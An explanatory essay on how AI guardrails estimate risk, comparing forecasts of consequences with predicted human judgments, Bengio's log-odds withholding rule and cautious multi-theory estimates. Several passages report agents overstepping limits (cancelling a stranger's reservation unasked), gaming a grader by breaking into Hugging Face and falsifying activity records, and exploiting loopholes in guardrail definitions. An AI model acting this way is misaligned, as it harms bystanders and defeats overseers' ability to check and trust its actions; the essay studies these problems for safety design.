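The laboratory result applies to the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced AI. The trial took eight weeks of laboratory work and another six months to publish. Experts can give an opinion about a new model on the day of its release, but the results of a trial like this may not come out until newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

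## Predicting consequences and letting people judge them

The experts who forecast the laboratory trial misjudged how many novices would succeed, but they didn't need a trial to know that spreading a dangerous virus would be terrible. People can often tell how bad a result would be even when they can't tell how likely it is. Several designs therefore divide the work: a model forecasts the possible consequences of an action, and people decide how bad each one would be. The risk of action a in context x is then

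sum over c of P(c | do(a), x) × v(c)

where c is a possible consequence and v(c) is its badness. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a formula of this kind, in which v(c) is the probability that the resulting state counts as harmful.

If v(c) is 1 for a specified harm and 0 for everything else, the sum is the ordinary outcome target. If v(c) is the share of people who would call c harmful, the sum is the chance that a randomly chosen person would object after seeing what happened. With a judgment target, the AI also predicts objections, but from people who have seen only the action.

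Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, apply this division to an agent that proposes to install a software patch. People define the unacceptable harms, the risk thresholds and the decisions that need human approval. The model estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, to interrupt an essential service and to introduce another weakness. Ordinary software then compares these estimates with the thresholds.

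### Opposite verdicts on the same actions

Suppose an agent that looks after a clinic's computers proposes two actions, installing the latest update on the pharmacy server and forcing the patient database to stop and restart. Raters who see only the proposals object to the update 5% of the time and to the forced restart 80% of the time, so a guardrail that predicts their verdicts allows the update and blocks the restart.

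Other raters never see the proposals. They see the forecast consequences and score the badness of each from 0 to 100:

| Consequence | Chance | Badness | Chance × badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update: everything works | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Update: pharmacy offline for an hour | 8% | 10 | 0.8 |
| Update: some prescriptions show the wrong dose | 2% | 90 | 1.8 |
| Stop: database restarts after a short pause | 99% | 0 | 0 |
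| Stop: one unsaved note is lost | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

The update has a risk of 2.6 and the forced stop a risk of 0.05. If the clinic blocks anything above 1, it now blocks the update and allows the forced stop, reversing both verdicts. The two groups of raters may have the same values, but only the second group knew what the actions could do.

The multiplication makes sense only if an outcome with twice the badness score is twice as bad. Scoring a spell of wrong doses at 90 and a one-hour outage at 10 implies that the wrong doses are as bad as nine outages. Raters who would accept 500 outages to prevent the wrong doses would have to score the wrong doses at 5,000, but the scale ends at 100. A developer can avoid this problem by asking raters how many outages would be as bad as one spell of wrong doses.

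### More consequences than people can rate

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an early design in which an agent predicts possible futures and people assign values to them. People could not rate every future, so the design needs a way to fill in the missing ratings. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that filling them in is easier than it seems, because people value many things as a means to other things they value. A model could use the fact that people value their health and their families to infer that they would hate a new kind of catastrophe, even if nobody had rated it.

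This part of the system still predicts human judgments, since the inferred ratings are estimates of how people would rate a described result. The task is narrower, though, because the model doesn't have to copy people's guesses about what an action will do.

The forecast also has to identify the right consequence, because people can't rate one that it leaves out. Zhao and colleagues found that when forecasting beyond an agent's next action, several models also became much worse at naming even one of the rules the agent went on to break. Chen and colleagues found that open-weight models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. After training on a stronger model's forecasts, a small model kept an agent within the rules about as well as the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

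### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a similar division for governments. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which could combine GDP with things like health, leisure and the environment. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. A policy would become law when the betting clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

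The market makes this estimate with bets that are called off if their condition isn't met. Some traders bet on future welfare if the policy passes, and get their money back if it doesn't. Others bet on future welfare if the policy is rejected. If the prices imply a welfare score of 103 with the policy and 101 without it, the policy passes.

In the formula for risk, the representatives supply v and the market supplies P. Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a reason to forecast carefully that paid annotators don't. But the representatives must write down the whole welfare formula in advance, so no one can judge an unexpected result to be bad after seeing it.

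*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* objects that the called-off bets in such markets estimate P(welfare | policy passes), but the decision requires P(welfare | do(pass policy)). In the essay's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade a contract on each coin that pays $1 for heads. The organiser flips only the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

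Coin A has a slightly better chance of heads, so it would be the better choice if you had to flip one now. But B can have the higher price, because a trader should pay more for it. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the bet will go ahead and the trader will win.

Hanson replied that prices settle on the conditional estimate that wins bets, and that this estimate is the one to use for decisions. Another commenter argued that the distortion mostly affects options unlikely to be chosen, so the market could still pick the best option while mispricing the rest. The essay recommends treating these markets like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among others. The same caution applies to a risk estimator trained on the engineers' records of deleted folders.

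### The Scientist AI guardrail

The Scientist AI's guardrail asks for P(H | do(a)) directly. It works as follows:

1. The designers name a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "someone uses this answer to make a toxin".
2. The predictor estimates the chance of H if the system releases its answer.
3. It estimates the chance of H if the system withholds the answer.
4. The scaffold withholds the answer if the first estimate exceeds the second by too much.

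Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The scaffold withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers choose.

Suppose releasing an answer raises the chance of H from 1% to 3%. The odds rise from 1/99 to 3/97, or by a factor of 3.06. The logarithm of 3.06 is 1.12, so the scaffold withholds the answer if α is 1 and releases it if α is 1.2. The table compares this rise with two others:

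| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Rise in log-odds | Result if α is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Withhold |
| 50% | 52% | 0.08 | Release |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 1.10 | Withhold |

The first two answers each add two harmful events per 100 releases, but the rule blocks only the first of them. It also blocks the third, which adds just one per 50,000. Log-odds therefore work better for rare catastrophes, where tripling a tiny chance may be unacceptable, than for common harms. An operator who wants to minimise the expected number of harms should compare probabilities instead.

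The wording of H also affects how much an answer changes the estimated risk. If H is "somebody in the world makes this toxin this year", the chance may already be high, and a single answer will hardly change it. If H is "this user makes the toxin", the same answer could raise the log-odds a lot. In LawZero's toxin example, releasing the answer carries a 30% risk. With α at 1, the scaffold would withhold the answer unless the risk without it was already at least about 14%.

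The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. A user who asks how to treat a poisoning may be worse off with no answer, and Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis. An agent also needs a safe default action, since stopping halfway through a task can cause damage.

Small increases can also add up. If each of 50 answers raises the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects simply add, the total rise is 5, which takes a 1% risk to 60% even though each answer is well below a threshold of 1. The design therefore has a second limit for the whole deployment, which designers could divide into a budget for each release. They would first have to establish how the risks of separate answers combine.

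### Caution about what the words mean

"Serious harm to the user's health" could mean a stay in hospital or include any lasting symptom. The Scientist AI is supposed to give each reading a probability.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the designers meant the narrow reading and a 30% chance that they meant the broad one. Without the answer, the chance of harm is 0.5% on either reading. With it, the chance stays at 0.5% on the narrow reading but rises to 6% on the broad one. The weighted average is then 2.15%, a rise of about 1.5 in log-odds, so the scaffold withholds the answer if α is 1. A model that used only the more likely reading would find no increase in risk and release the answer.

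This protects users only if the predictor gives the intended reading some weight. Bengio and colleagues assume it will, given enough data and computing power.

### Caution about which theory is true

The predictor may also be unsure how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares this uncertainty to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the person who correctly predicts harm is in the minority. A safer rule is to use the highest risk any member predicts, after excluding members whose theories fit the evidence badly.

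For example, an agent proposes to change a setting on a server, and four theories of the server remain possible:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 3%. The paper proposes two more cautious estimates. One takes the theory whose row has the largest product of its two numbers and uses that theory's chance of harm. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 20%. If the true theory is one of those considered, the true risk will be no higher than this estimate once there are enough independent observations from an unchanging source.

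The other estimate also works when observations depend on one another or conditions change. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction k of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then takes the highest risk among the theories it kept. With k at 0.2, it keeps A and B and gives a risk of 1%. Lowering k to 0.05 adds C and raises the estimate to 20%, and lowering it to 0.005 adds D and raises the estimate to 90%.

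To be 95% sure that the true risk never exceeds the estimate, k must be less than 5% of the true theory's probability before any data arrived. If that probability was one in a thousand, k must be below 0.00005. The guarantee therefore requires the guardrail to take very unlikely theories into account.

A guardrail that acts on C's estimate of 20% will block many actions like this one, often as false alarms. If the probabilities in the table are right, A or B is true in nine out of ten such cases, and the true risk is then 1% or less.

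The paper's experiment shows the same problem. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards for up to 25 turns, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion that ended the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail. When k was very small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When k was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

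### Informed judgment as a third target

A developer could also try to predict informed judgment, the verdict people would reach with all the facts and time to reflect. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. Firth's observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no personal stake in the matter, and is otherwise a normal person.

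In 1986 Peter Railton gave a related account, in which what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want. Railton describes a dehydrated traveller, Lonnie, who craves milk, although milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. Railton's account suits harm to a user, whose own values should count most, while Firth's suits conflicts between people, where the judge should not take sides.

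The judgment of people who know what happened matches an outcome target if H means "a result that informed people would call harmful". But developers usually define H more narrowly and in advance. Informed judges can recognise a harm that nobody listed, such as the loneliness that the toxicity filter caused. They can also object to an action that has no further effects. If an agent reads someone's diary and tells nobody, no database is lost and no one gets hurt, but most people would still mind.

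Outcomes and judgments can also differ because of luck. Suppose a chatbot guesses the dose of a medicine and happens to be right. The patient is fine, so H did not occur, but an informed judge would still call the guess reckless. The developer therefore has to decide whether the imagined judge knows the result or only the odds. A judge who knows only the odds will agree more closely with a good forecast of harm. Knowing the result will bring the judge closer to the record of what happened, but it can also make a reasonable decision look foolish.

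Nobody can collect fully informed judgments, because nobody knows all the facts. One approximation is to have people rate an action in hindsight, as in the shopping experiment. Another is to show raters the action's forecast consequences, which can be done before anyone acts. This second method depends on unslanted forecasts, so the developer should train the forecaster on what happened and never reward it for winning the raters' approval.

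### Where the division can break down

Having a model predict consequences and people judge them assumes that the model can describe the facts without making value judgments. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that it could cancel other people's reservations through the booking system, so it removed the first person on the list. The user hadn't asked for this, and the agent couldn't restore the reservation.

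Choosing which facts to mention in a forecast requires a judgment about what matters. Raters would have approved the action if told "The user moves from fourth place to third," but they would probably have objected if told "A stranger loses a reservation and can't get it back." Both forecasts would have been accurate. A developer can reduce this problem by requiring forecasts to cover everyone affected and letting raters ask the model further questions, but can't remove it, because every action has more consequences than anyone could list.

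This approach also assumes that people judge outcomes better than actions. That is probably true for software commands and shopping advice, but less clear for unfamiliar or gradual changes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that people would be rating futures they had only imagined. Raters who imagined a social media feed with no insults would probably have called it an improvement. If two sales methods lead to the same purchase but one relies on a lie, raters who see only the purchase will score them equally. A developer can add the lie to the description, but then the raters are judging the action again.

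The most difficult assumption is that the named event, H, will still cover the harms that matter after an AI has searched for ways around it. If H is "the company loses data that it can't restore", an agent can get a low risk score for a plan that leaks the data. Bengio and colleagues concede that specifying an H without such gaps would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system. Nobody trains the predictor to avoid H, so its training doesn't reward finding loopholes in H. But this reply doesn't cover a separate agent whose developer rewards it for getting plans past the guardrail.

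Agents do look for such loopholes. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents taking a cybersecurity test had reached the public internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each agent was supposed to exploit a software flaw to obtain a secret code, but the agents had found a way to calculate the codes without doing so. According to Lu and Bengio, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked and make their answers look legitimate. The grader checked only the codes, not how the agents had obtained them. The agents also developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run.

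The cautious rule for choosing among theories offers some protection against false records. As long as the records are accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, and the rule will probably keep both if k is small enough. If it does, and the designers count tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before any false record exists.

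### When people's judgment is the right target

When the question is what a community permits, the best estimator predicts what its members would decide, because their decision determines the answer. If the members of a forum for grieving parents don't want jokes about death, such a joke breaks their rule whether or not it upsets anyone. An estimator that predicted distress instead could miss jokes the members would forbid, or flag ones they would permit.

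Judgment also matters where people have a right to challenge a decision. A user whose post is removed can argue that a moderator misread the rule, and another person can read the rule and the post and decide who is right. A forecast that the post raises the chance of violence from 1% to 3% is much harder to contest, especially when someone else would commit the violence. The user would need evidence about what hundreds of similar posts had led to.

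However, a prediction of people's judgment doesn't have the same standing as their decision. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) distinguishes predicting what will happen, evaluating a case against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising action on those grounds. A system's skill at applying a rubric doesn't show that the rubric covers what an organisation ought to care about. Even an estimator that always predicted a jury's verdict correctly would not give the defendant a trial. So where legitimacy matters, the estimator can sort cases, but a person or body with the authority to decide should hear appeals.

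The choice of target therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Suitable target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that could destroy data | Outcome | Engineers can name the event and check whether it happened |
| Answers that could help someone make a weapon | Outcome, estimated cautiously | The harm is catastrophic, and withholding an answer usually costs little |
| Medical or financial advice | Forecast outcomes, valued by the person affected | People differ in which risks they would accept |
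| Comments on a forum | Judgment of its members | The rule concerns what they permit |
| Access to private files | Judgment of the action, plus a forecast of leaks | Reading a file can wrong someone even if nothing follows |
| Investigating a family | Forecast outcomes, with an official deciding | The family needs someone who can explain the decision and reverse it |

An operator who uses both targets should report the scores separately. Someone appealing a block needs to know whether it was based on the action itself or on its predicted consequences, because contesting each requires different evidence.
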